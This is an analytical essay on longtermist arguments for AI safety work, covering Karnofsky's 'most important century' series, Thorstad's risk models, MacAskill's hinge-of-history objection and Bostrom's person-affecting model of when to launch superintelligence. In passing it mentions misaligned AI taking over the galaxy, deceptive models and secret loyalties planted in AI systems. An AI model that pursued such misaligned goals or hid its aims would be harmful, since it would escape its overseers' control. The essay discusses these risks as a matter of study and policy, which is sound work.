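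## The most important century argument and what it favours doing now

A donor who accepts the longtermist figures for AI safety might still ask why the money should be spent this decade. If humanity lasts a million years, people in 10,000 centuries could try to protect the future, and most of them will know more than we do. Holden Karnofsky answers that advanced AI may give people alive now a chance that no later generation will have. He made the case in 2021, while helping to run Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), in Cold Takes' *"Most important century" series*, eleven posts on his blog. In an interview that year, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he explained that the foundation was making very large decisions based on this belief, although nobody had written down the whole argument for sceptics to attack.

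### From automated research to a lasting civilisation

Karnofsky starts from economic growth. For most of history, more food allowed more people to live, more people had more ideas, and the ideas produced more food. In an example from his Cold Takes summary, *The "most important century" blog post series*, eight ideas that each raise output by half turn 8 units of food into 205. That feeds 205 people, who then have ideas of their own. This feedback loop made growth speed up. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra output made people richer instead of more numerous. The world economy now grows by a few per cent a year.

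AI could restore this feedback loop. Karnofsky imagines a system that can do everything people do to advance science and technology, and calls it PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. Its owners could spend their profits on more copies, which would invent more things and earn the money for still more copies. In standard growth models, output then goes to infinity within the century. Real output can't become infinite, so the models show only that growth would accelerate until it reached a physical limit. Even so, Karnofsky suggested in the interview that technology we might have expected in 100,000 years could arrive in ten.

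His main example of such technology is digital people, which are conscious computer simulations of people. They could copy themselves, think much faster than we do, and live around other stars. Misaligned AI systems, whose aims conflict with ours, might spread through the galaxy in their place.

The last step in Karnofsky's argument is that whatever civilisation results might stay much the same for billions of years, which he calls lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he argues, much as MacAskill does, that technology could remove the things that have upset rulers' plans in the past. His extreme case is a society of digital people, who need not age and whose every act is visible to whoever runs their computers. An open society can also choose permanence in any year, and may never be able to reverse that choice.

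War between societies is harder to remove, an objection raised on the blog Overcoming Bias. Karnofsky replies that a country that built PASTA a few months early might gain the equivalent of a lead of several centuries and face no serious rival. The major powers might instead divide up the galaxy, or space settlements might prove easier to defend than to attack. If competition continues, its results could still be predictable, with most of the galaxy going to beings that do little except pursue resources.

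Karnofsky admits that lock-in is one of the less developed parts of the series, but says most of the argument survives without it, because this century would still be our last chance to shape the transition to a world that humans no longer run. That may be reason enough to urge people to pay attention. But the longtermist calculation is weaker without lock-in. If billions of unpredictable years follow the transition, the effects of what we do now may fade, as in Tarsney's models, and most of the future people in the calculation would no longer depend on us.

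In Cold Takes' *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, Karnofsky distinguishes a weaker and a stronger sense of the phrase. In the weaker sense, this century matters most for humanity because humans as we know them will stop being the main force in world events. In the stronger sense, it matters most for all intelligent life in the galaxy because civilisations will fix their values for good. If something like PASTA arrives this century, he gives the weaker claim at least a 50% chance and the stronger claim at least 25%. He put the chance of it arriving at about two-thirds, so the overall probabilities are at least a third and a sixth. On these rough numbers, a person can take the argument very seriously without thinking its title is probably true.

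### The forecasts of 2021 and timelines now

In 2021 Karnofsky forecast a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He relied mainly on a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which estimated when people could afford enough computing power to train such a system, based on comparisons with animal brains and evolution. No AI model then performed even 1% as much computation as a human brain. Karnofsky stressed that no field of experts studied the question, so there was no expert consensus for or against his forecasts.

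Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls that the foundation's researchers summed up the hypotheses they were investigating as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Opinion on "soon" has changed a lot since 2021. Cotra has told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that she expects AI to beat the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic told the US government to expect systems on a par with Nobel Prize winners even sooner, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that this was too early. In July 2025, Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic that year, described humanity in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* as "potentially about to introduce the second advanced species ever", after ourselves.

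Opinion has also swung back and forth. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would take a decade to get right. Two months later, new coding agents made Karpathy feel left behind in his own profession. Wiblin also cites firmer evidence from METR, a group that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that the best model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a professional. That length doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months afterwards. By July 2026, models were often completing tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours.

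Wiblin also warns that these tasks are unusually tidy and that coding is only one part of AI research. Both points bear on how complete the automation must be, which Karnofsky regards as a more serious weak point than lock-in. If AI did 90% of the work in a research project instantly and people still had to do the other 10% at their usual speed, the project would finish only ten times sooner. That is a large speedup, but an explosion requires AI to do the messier remaining work too.

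If timelines are short, it is a mistake to put off stranger dangers until present harms are dealt with. In a guide to his AI writing on Cold Takes, Karnofsky says the "wilder, wackier" risks are not merely long-run problems that can wait for the short-run ones. He also doubts that society can adapt as it goes. Legislatures took years to respond to biased hiring software, even though they could watch it operate. During a research explosion, the equivalent of decades of technical change might pass before a law came into force.

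### How much depends on later centuries being safer

An early date makes the work urgent, but the work's value depends heavily on what happens to risk after this century. Thorstad showed this with a short model in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023).

Suppose every century carries the same existential risk r, and every century that humanity survives is worth v. This century then has an expected value of v(1 − r), the next has v(1 − r)², and so on, for a total of v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth only 4v. A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by f·r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, or v/r in total, so the project adds f·r × v/r = f·v.

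The risk r cancels out, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v, a tenth of the value of a century, whether r is high or low. Removing this century's risk entirely would be worth one century. A high risk makes reducing it more urgent, but it also means that humanity will probably not last long even if it survives this century.

The result changes if we live in a "time of perils", a period when risk is high but will fall very low if humanity survives it. If risk falls to s per century after this one, surviving this century is worth v/s, and the project adds f·r·v/s. With f = 0.1, r = 0.2 and s = 0.001, the gain is 20v, or 200 times the 0.1v from the model with constant risk.

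The fall in risk has to be both deep and early. If risk drops to 1% a century instead of 0.1%, the gain is 2v. If it drops to 0.1% but takes longer to do so, the same formula, extended to several dangerous centuries at 20% each, gives these results:

| Dangerous centuries, counting this one | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20v |
| 2 | 16v |
| 10 | 2.8v |
| 20 | 0.39v |
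| 50 | 0.10v |

If humanity faces 20 dangerous centuries, it has only a 1.4% chance of surviving the other 19, so saving it from this one would rarely bring it to lasting safety. Karnofsky's claim that AI will settle humanity's long-term future within decades therefore strengthens the longtermist case much more than the claim that AI is dangerous does alone.

Even a donor who gives the time of perils only a 10% chance, and otherwise expects constant risk, gets an average gain of about 2.1v, or 21 times the gain under constant risk. The gain also grows if later centuries are worth more than earlier ones. If the next century is worth 2v, the one after it 3v and so on, the gain under constant risk rises from 0.1v to 0.5v.

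Thorstad considers several reasons to expect safer centuries, including that humanity will settle space, grow richer or grow wiser, and finds them unconvincing. Karnofsky's series suggests a different reason, which is that a civilisation with PASTA might control its surroundings well enough to prevent most later disasters. But the rapid invention that PASTA makes possible could also produce new weapons faster than defences. A stable future can also be disastrous, since a permanent dictatorship may face very little risk of collapse and still waste most of the future's potential. The longtermist needs reasons to think that surviving the arrival of advanced AI leads to a world both safe and good, and the series gives fewer reasons for this than for expecting drastic change.

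### Whether a special century is too unlikely to believe

Some philosophers doubt the claim before looking at any evidence about AI. MacAskill gives the best-known argument for this doubt in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, whose title borrows a phrase from the philosopher Derek Parfit. He defines the hinge of history as the time when a person can do the most expected good with an extra unit of resources spent directly.

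If humanity lasts for 10,000 centuries and we know nothing else, the chance that ours is the most important is one in 10,000. To raise that to even odds, we would need evidence about 10,000 times more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Forecasts of AI and readings of economic history are seldom that reliable, and MacAskill thinks we should suspect a mistake in our reasoning before accepting the claim. He also argues that people centuries ago were poorly placed to help the distant future because they knew so little. Our knowledge is still growing, so our successors will probably be better placed than we are.

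In reply to an early version of MacAskill's argument, the philosopher Toby Ord said that the starting probability should not be spread evenly over time. Extinction and lock-in can each happen only once, and either would end the influence of everyone who came later, so the most influential time is more likely to come early. Humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries without such an event. One standard rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened puts it at about one in 3,000 for the next century. That is still low, but it doesn't shrink as the assumed future grows. Under MacAskill's even spread it does shrink, so a longtermist who expects a vast future must find it less credible that the present is special.

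Karnofsky replies that every view of our position is strange. Even if humanity doesn't spread through the galaxy for another 100,000 years, we live in the tiny slice of time when the galaxy goes from almost lifeless to inhabited. Economic growth is also unusually fast now. 80,000 Hours' *This could be the most important century* puts it at under 0.1% a year for the first 99% of human history and at over 2% since about 1800. Karnofsky calculates that growth at the current rate can hardly last another 8,200 years, because the galaxy would run out of atoms. The period of fast growth therefore covers at most about 100 centuries. Anyone who assumes the hinge falls within that period can start by giving our century about a one in 100 chance of being it, and ordinary evidence could raise that to a serious probability. Assuming the hinge falls within the period is open to question, but it is less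 of a leap than picking out one century.

MacAskill has also changed his mind. In 2025 he estimated that this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty over the long-run future, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that this century is almost certainly an ordinary one.

I find it helpful to separate stakes from influence.

MacAskill's definition concerns what extra money or work can achieve, while Karnofsky's mostly concerns how much is at stake. If a century decided everything but nobody living in it knew which grants would help, it would rank high on Karnofsky's definition and low on MacAskill's. Karnofsky accepts this difficulty, saying that people alive now can affect huge numbers of future people if they can make sense of the situation, which he calls a big "if".

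### Caution and competition

In Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky ranks four ways the arrival of advanced AI might go. Misaligned AI is the worst. A world in which rival powers with extremely advanced technology race or fight to spread through space is slightly better. It would be better still if governments negotiated limits beforehand, and best if the world put off every irreversible step until people had time to decide together what they want.

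People who use what Karnofsky calls the "caution" frame worry about how the change happens, so they want less haste and more trust between countries. People who use the "competition" frame care most about who leads, because the first country or company to have PASTA may make the decisions for everyone else. People using different frames can reach opposite conclusions about the same action.

| Act | Caution | Competition |
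|---|---|---|
| Subsidise AI development in a democracy | Harmful: leaves less time for safety work | Helpful: makes a democracy likelier to lead |
| Speed up a company with wise leaders | Usually harmful: adds to the race | Helpful: puts better people in charge |
| Take a hard line against a rival power | Harmful: destroys trust | Often helpful: protects the lead |
| Protect AI systems from theft | Helpful: keeps them from reckless developers | Helpful: protects the lead |

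Much of the disagreement depends on how hard it is to align AI. In an invented example, an aligned future is worth 100 if a democracy leads and 40 if a dictatorship does, and a misaligned one is worth nothing. A subsidy raises the democracy's chance of leading from 50% to 60%, but the extra haste adds five percentage points to the risk of misalignment. The subsidy raises the expected value from 63 to 64.6 if that risk started at 10%, but lowers it from 35 to 34.2 if the risk started at 50%. The break-even starting risk is about 37%.

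Specialists disagree about which side of such a line we are on. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. Some respondents gave alignment problems less than a 5% chance of drastically worsening the future, others gave more than 95%, and the remaining answers were spread across almost the whole range in between.

Karnofsky took both frames seriously but feared people would overrate competition. He thought beating the bad guys is more exciting than avoiding an impersonal accident, speeding up a favoured company can be lucrative, and people are too confident about who the good guys are. He also noted a mixed position, in which a cautious person wants to move fast now so that one country gains a clear lead and can slow down safely later.

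Anthropic's critics now attack a version of that mixed position. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) describes the company's plan as racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to do alignment research until its lead runs out. CA23 expects that lead to be under a month, which would leave little time for research, but grants that commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy and that the company has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices.

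Karnofsky defended working at such a company in his 2025 interview. He argued that many AI developers want to race and aren't just keeping up with the others, so if everyone who shared his fears left the industry, progress would slow only slightly and the remaining companies would be less careful. He would still prefer slower progress overall. His argument depends on a prediction about how rivals would behave, and he has a large stake in the answer because he is married to Anthropic's president. Wiblin records that Karnofsky himself says he is not neutral.

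### From vigilance to a list of jobs

In 2021 Karnofsky thought a few kinds of action would help whichever frame turned out to be right. He called them robustly helpful:

- technical research on alignment
- research into the open strategic questions, such as how quickly AI will advance
- work towards governments with more thoughtful leaders and more inclusive values
- building a community of people who take the problem seriously and care about the whole world's future

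The role of donations was uncertain. Karnofsky wrote that even $1 trillion sent to the right place would not let everyone stop worrying, because too few people understood the problem well enough to spend it.

"Robustly" may be too strong for some of these. A method that makes AI do what people want also makes it easier to sell, and the profits can pay for faster development. Drawing attention to powerful AI may alarm some people and tempt others to build it first. By 2023 Karnofsky had come to think that people tended to conclude from publicity that AI is powerful and that people like them should be the ones to build it.

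Because of this uncertainty, Karnofsky ended the series, in *Call to Vigilance*, without the usual call to action. He asked convinced readers to take the robustly good actions open to them, and otherwise to learn about AI, meet others with the same interest and move their careers to where they could be useful later. He also asked them not to rush to "do something" and then move on.

Karnofsky became more specific in a second series. In *Implications of The Most Important Century*, he conceded that the original had said little about what to do and promised to concentrate on misaligned AI. He advised governments mostly to prepare and wait in *How major governments can help with the most important century*, published on Cold Takes. Governments find it harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense, and he thought they leaned too far towards competition. He wanted them to hire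 people who understood the largest risks, fund alignment research and find out how far other countries had got with AI, partly so that they would not race against an imaginary rival.

Cold Takes' *What AI companies can do today to help* recommends that companies do alignment research, maintain unusually strong security and give fewer flashy demonstrations. It also recommends legal structures that let directors turn down a profitable but dangerous product, since shareholders in an ordinary corporation might sue them for doing so. It advises companies to decide in advance when they would stop training stronger models, and to choose investors who would accept that decision. But a careful company also has to stay successful enough to have influence, and Karnofsky compares balancing the two to walking a tightrope.

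For individuals, Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century* ranks full-time work above anything people can do in their spare time. Karnofsky thought one more good person in information security might be worth as much as one more in alignment. He also warned readers against taking a job that was a poor fit or acting as if it were time to be a hero. He advised them to save enough money to change careers when a better opening came.

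The reasons for waiting weakened over the next two years. In January 2024, Karnofsky reported in *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* that well-organised employers now had clear work to offer. Much of it contributed to a system in which testers check AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon, and the developer must add protections or stop if a model has them. He now saw such international standards as central. By July 2025 he could list 39 projects he wanted to see, including training deceptive models to study deception and preventing anyone from planting secret loyalties in an AI system.

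He said in 2025 that he saw no way to get risk low without government policy, but he recommended pressing companies for cheap measures in the meantime. His model was the campaign for cage-free eggs, which Open Philanthropy funded. Campaigners won pledges from many companies at a time when they couldn't get laws passed against factory farming, and he estimated that companies had kept about half or more of the pledges.

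### Which actions rise and which fall

If transformative AI may arrive within a few years, a project's value depends partly on whether it finishes before then. Karnofsky's 2021 forecast of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 is equivalent to about 1.8% a year, if the chance is the same every year. At that rate, a ten-year project has an 84% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. A forecast of a 50% chance within the next six years is equivalent to about 11% a year, which gives the same project only a 31% chance of finishing in time.

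Slow projects therefore rank lower, including new academic fields, treaties that need a decade of diplomacy, and careers that lead to influence only near their end. At 11% a year, though, a ten-year project still beats a one-year project if it would do about three times as much good when finished. Community building, which Karnofsky recommended in 2021, also ranks lower relative to direct work, because a student who hears of the problem today may need five years to become useful.

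AI itself may also change the order. Karnofsky suggested in 2025 that a few months of roughly human-level AI could supply millions of person-years of safety work. If he is right, people now gain less from doing research that such systems could soon do, and more from making the early systems trustworthy enough to do it.

The same arithmetic applies to whether to give now or later. Patient longtermists favour waiting because it lets a donor earn a return and learn which projects work. MacAskill's doubts that we live at the hinge of history also support waiting. Suppose investments return 5% a year after inflation, good projects stay equally good, and money is useless once transformative AI has arrived. Waiting a year then does more good only if the chance of arrival that year is below about 4.8%, so the donor should wait if the chance is 1.8% and give now if it is 11%.

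Donors might still have reason to hold money back, since it could remain useful after transformative AI arrives, or be most useful just before, when the dangers are clearest. In 2023 Karnofsky saw few obvious places to donate and suggested setting money aside in investments likely to grow if AI became much more capable, so that the fund would be largest when AI mattered most. Two years later he had 39 projects on his list, so a lack of things to fund was no longer much of a reason to wait.

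Expected gifts from other donors are a reason to give soon, regardless of when one expects advanced AI. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, which would be worth about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. That is nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has given away in its history. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting biological threats at the non-profit SecureBio, reasoned that if much more money is coming next year, a dollar given before then does more good.

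Most work on present harms drops in this ranking unless it also affects how the world gets through the arrival of advanced AI. In his advice to companies, Karnofsky broadly supports limits that stop people from using AI to make pornography or misleading images, but he does not consider them a key way to reduce the risks he writes about. He thinks the hype from an impressive demonstration could be more dangerous than those direct harms. An audit of hiring software would probably rank low for the same reason. It would rank higher if it trained inspectors or established a legal right to examine a company's AI systems, since the standards he favours need both.

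## Bostrom's calculation for people who are already alive

Someone who gives no weight to future generations can still worry about AI, because a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people alive today. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*, called longtermism an interesting philosophy but doubted that it adds much when people explain why AI is dangerous. He quoted Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, when most people now alive should still be living.

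The researcher Carl Shulman argued in an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*, that the risk of a disaster killing billions of people is alarmingly high and that governments could reduce it at a reasonable cost. US agencies already spend up to $4 million to save one life. At that price, the death of every American would be a loss of about $1,300 trillion, so cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth $13 trillion to the United States alone. Todd guessed that such a cut would cost $100 billion.

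Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, add that democratic governments cannot use the longtermist argument as a guide to policy, because it would justify reducing existential risk even if this required extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies preventing catastrophes without the longtermist argument.

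AI safety spending is harder to justify for donors than for governments, because bednets save a life for about $4,500, nearly 900 times less than $4 million. The forum post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* uses an estimate that $250 billion would remove 1% of the existential risk from biology. If that risk is 3% this century, the money would save living people at about $104,000 each. The post calls this figure conservative and gives $1,000 as a rough best guess. A reader commented that the first billion dollars does far more good than later billions, so a donor who counts only living people could easily prefer bednets. The case for AI safety without longtermism is therefore strong for governments but unsettled for donors.

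All these calculations treat AI only as a danger. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also counts what living people might gain from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and reaches a conclusion that many longtermists reject. He takes a person-affecting view, under which an act is better or worse only because of how it affects particular people, in this case those alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

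### The highest risk worth taking

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that without it people have an average of 40 years left, roughly the gap between world life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.

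Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The general version allows for changes in the quality of life. If people face the same chance of death m every year, their life expectancy is 1/m. Call the yearly chance of death m0 before superintelligence and m1 after it, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. Never launching is then worth q0/m0, and launching is worth (1 − x) × q1/m1. Launching is better if

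x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

The threshold depends heavily on how much life people gain. If ageing proves hard to cure and superintelligence adds only 20 years, the threshold falls to 33%.

Discounting later years of life, in addition to accounting for the chance of dying first, also lowers the threshold. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years count as about 33, and the ordinary 40 years count as about 18. Bostrom uses this rate to study delay. The last two thresholds below come from applying his formulas to the simple choice.

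| Life after a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, same quality | 97.1% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good | 98.6% |
| 60 years, same quality | 33.3% |
| 60 years, twice as good | 66.7% |
| 1,400 years, same quality, discounted at 3% | 44% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good, discounted at 3% | 72% |

Discounting weakens the longtermist case for preventing extinction, but for people already alive it can strengthen the case for caution, because it reduces the value of what they could gain by risking the life they have.

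### How long to wait for a safer launch

In practice people could launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom assumes that each year this research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk and 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes.

Suppose the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year cuts the risk to 18%, which saves 2% of the population in expectation. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and four in five of them would have survived a launch today, so waiting also loses 2%. The gain and the loss almost cancel, so the best delay is only eight months. At a starting risk of 50%, the first year of waiting saves 5% of the population and loses little more than 1%, so the best delay is 9.4 years.

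An early launch is best when research is either fast or slow. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is under two years if research removes 90% of the risk annually, because the danger soon becomes small. If research removes only 1% annually, launching at once is best, because too many people would die waiting for a slightly safer system.

Bostrom then adds discounting, better quality of life and diminishing value of extra years. The last of these means that ten more years matter more to someone who expects 30 than to someone who expects 1,390. These are the best delays when research removes 10% of the risk each year:

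| Assumptions | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good afterwards | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with diminishing value of extra years | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

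Discounting matters much more when safety research is slow. At a starting risk of 80% and progress of 1% a year, discounting lengthens the best delay from 14 years to 76. If quality of life doubles after the delay, the best delay falls to 27 years, because impatient people also dislike waiting for a better life.

People become slightly more cautious if each added year of life is worth less to them than the one before. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Under his central setting, taken from health economics, people would refuse that bet but accept one with the same prize and a 39% chance of death. They would still launch once the risk had fallen to about 21%, whether it started at 50% or 80%.

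The short delays also depend on a simplification that overstates how many people die during a delay. Because people have 40 years left on average, the formula assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year. The actual rate is lower because most deaths come in old age. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population. With 0.8% in the formula and 10% annual progress, launching becomes the better choice only once the risk is near 6%. Starting from 20%, that takes roughly ten years instead of eight months. The 97% threshold does not change, because it depends only on how long people live on average.

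### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom sums up his practical conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build AGI quickly and then wait a while before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study the system itself and use it to help with their work. Before then they have only weaker systems to study, and later they will have already solved the easier problems.

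In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away, and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Once AGI arrives, research removes 30% of the remaining risk in under four months and another quarter over the following year, before slowing to 5% a year again. The best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months if the risk today is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 2.2 years if it is 80%. If people could also bring AGI forward, the best plan at a risk of 20% or 50% is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. At a risk of 80%, bringing AGI forward is no longer worthwhile.

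The burst of progress is plausible, but the advice to hurry depends on its size, which is a guess. The advice also depends on somebody being able to pause. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months, shorter than many of the pauses he calculates. A government or an international agreement could enforce a longer pause, but he fears that either might drive the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. He concludes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

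Testing can work better than a fixed launch date, because developers can launch early if a system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In the scenario where AGI is five years away and nobody knows at the start how dangerous the system is, testing extends the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if those in charge let the results change their decision.

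Better medicine would mean fewer deaths during a pause. If the death rate fell to its post-launch level as soon as AGI became available, the best pause in the same five-year scenario, at a starting risk of 50%, would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the paper never estimates how likely such medical advances are without superintelligence, even though it accepts that they could justify a much longer delay.

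### Who gains from haste

The best launch date differs from person to person. Someone of 85 may not live through a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old probably will. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favors an earlier launch. Many people put present harms first out of concern for the worst off, but in Bostrom's calculation that concern supports taking a larger risk with everyone's life.

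In this calculation, present harms from AI only lower people's quality of life before the launch or raise their death rate. Both effects increase the risk worth taking. If biased software keeps someone out of work, then under the formula, that person has less to lose. An audit that gets them a job would improve their life without the risk of launching, but the only choice in the model is when to launch.

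The argument also assumes that everyone benefits. Several readers doubted this, and one suggested that only billionaires might get the long lives. If a successful launch gave 1,400 years to a tenth of the population and left everyone else with 40, the threshold would fall from 97% to 77%. If only one person in a hundred benefited, it would be 25%. The average also doesn't show that the other 99 would face that chance of death and gain nothing.

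Bostrom considers one view of fairness that would justify a longer wait, which holds that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from further years. The young then have the most to lose from an early launch. He replies that life seems complete by old age mainly because illness and loneliness so often come with it, and superintelligence is supposed to remove both. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

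### Consent, preferences and future generations

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who calls Bostrom one of the main influences on his thinking about AI, responded with alarm. His first objection in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. He accepts that asking everyone on Earth for consent would amount to a ban, but wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a gamble.

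The surgery comparison makes this objection stronger. A heart patient can refuse an operation without affecting anyone else's treatment, but a launch affects everyone, including those who said no. In the online discussion of his paper, Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that people can work out the consequences of a decision separately from the question of who ought to make it. He also expects the real decision to come from processes that are far from ideal. His reply defends doing the calculation, but it doesn't give any developer the right to act on the result.

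Häggström also doubts that people want what is good for them under Bostrom's model. He expects that an ordinary person would think it mad to be asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does discuss love for other people, but thinks its effects on when people would want a launch roughly cancel out. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier one for their parents. But this covers only people who are already alive, and Häggström cares about later generations too.

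The evidence on whether most people share that concern is mixed. One participant in the discussion pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people, when asked the question in its simplest form, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Another replied that governments plan many decades ahead for nuclear waste and climate change.

Even modest concern for future generations gives people good reason to wait much longer. A reader rebuilt the basic model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, purely self-interested people do best to wait eight months, and they can expect 1,120 years of life. Those who make the sacrifice wait 11 years and expect 1,008 years of life. The longer wait lowers the risk from about 19% to 6%.

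Häggström's final complaint is about the paper's presentation. He calls the sentence that limits the paper to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless advice as the mere output of a calculation. The limitation is easy to find in the second sentence of the abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reprinted that February. But the paper also states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy, and a hurried policymaker could easily remember only that.

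Bostrom told readers that he regards the person-affecting view as one possible component of a wider view, or as one group in a "moral parliament" where several ethical theories share influence, and not as his overall position. He defends examining one theory at a time, and had previously worked out what follows from counting all future people, as in his 2003 result on delay. He also said it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable". The figure is only the point at which life expectancy stops rising, in a model that ignores fairness and the diminishing value of extra years.

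A reader tested that distinction by supposing that someone could give 3% of humanity 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97%. Average life expectancy would be the same as after a launch with a 97% risk of killing everyone, so the two rank equally in the simple model. Yet the launch seems worse to anyone who cares about humanity's survival, since the killings leave some people to rebuild. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that many people object to such unequal outcomes. The life-expectancy calculation leaves out both of these moral considerations.

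Extinction is also the only kind of failure in the model. Bostrom points out that AI with the wrong goals might leave many people alive, in which case an even higher chance of misalignment could be tolerable. Another reader raised the opposite possibility, that whoever controls a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure could be worse than death, the highest risk worth taking is lower than the formula implies.

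### Trading lives against income and against humanity's survival

The economist Charles Jones has studied a similar gamble in which the main benefit is economic growth. In his 2024 model, which Bostrom summarises, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

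For example, suppose AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year at a 1% annual risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. Running the AI for another year gains them 10% of a year's consumption and loses them 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of a year's, so it is worth continuing. As people grow richer, each extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when they value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

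How soon they reach that point depends on how well-being rises with income. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being (a logarithmic curve), they stop after 40 years, having accepted a total extinction risk of 33%. If the curve flattens faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), they stop after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of about 4%.

Jones found that the planner should accept far more risk if AI also lowers death rates. People who already have plenty of goods gain little from having more, but they may still want more years to enjoy them. This largely explains why Bostrom finds such high risks tolerable. Someone who expects AI to make people richer but not to extend their lives much should be much more cautious.

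The same reasoning affects how much a society should spend on safety. Robert Hall and Jones argued in 2007 that richer societies should devote a growing share of their income to prolonging life. Jones suggested in 2016 that it may even be best to hold back growth, or to redirect research towards saving lives. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, removing a 1% chance of immediate death is worth about 2.4 years' consumption to someone with 40 years left. That would justify very large spending on AI safety, if it reduced the risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that faster growth might shorten the time of perils by making societies rich enough to pay for protection sooner.

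In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) instead asks when launching AI would give humanity as a whole the best chance of survival. Waiting makes AI safer but leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as engineered diseases. If those dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction and AI becomes 10% safer each year, the best time to launch is when AI's risk has fallen to about 1%. With the same rate of progress, Bostrom's basic formula for individuals gives about 19%. The figures differ because everyone alive today will die fairly soon without some medical breakthrough, while humanity could last a very long time.

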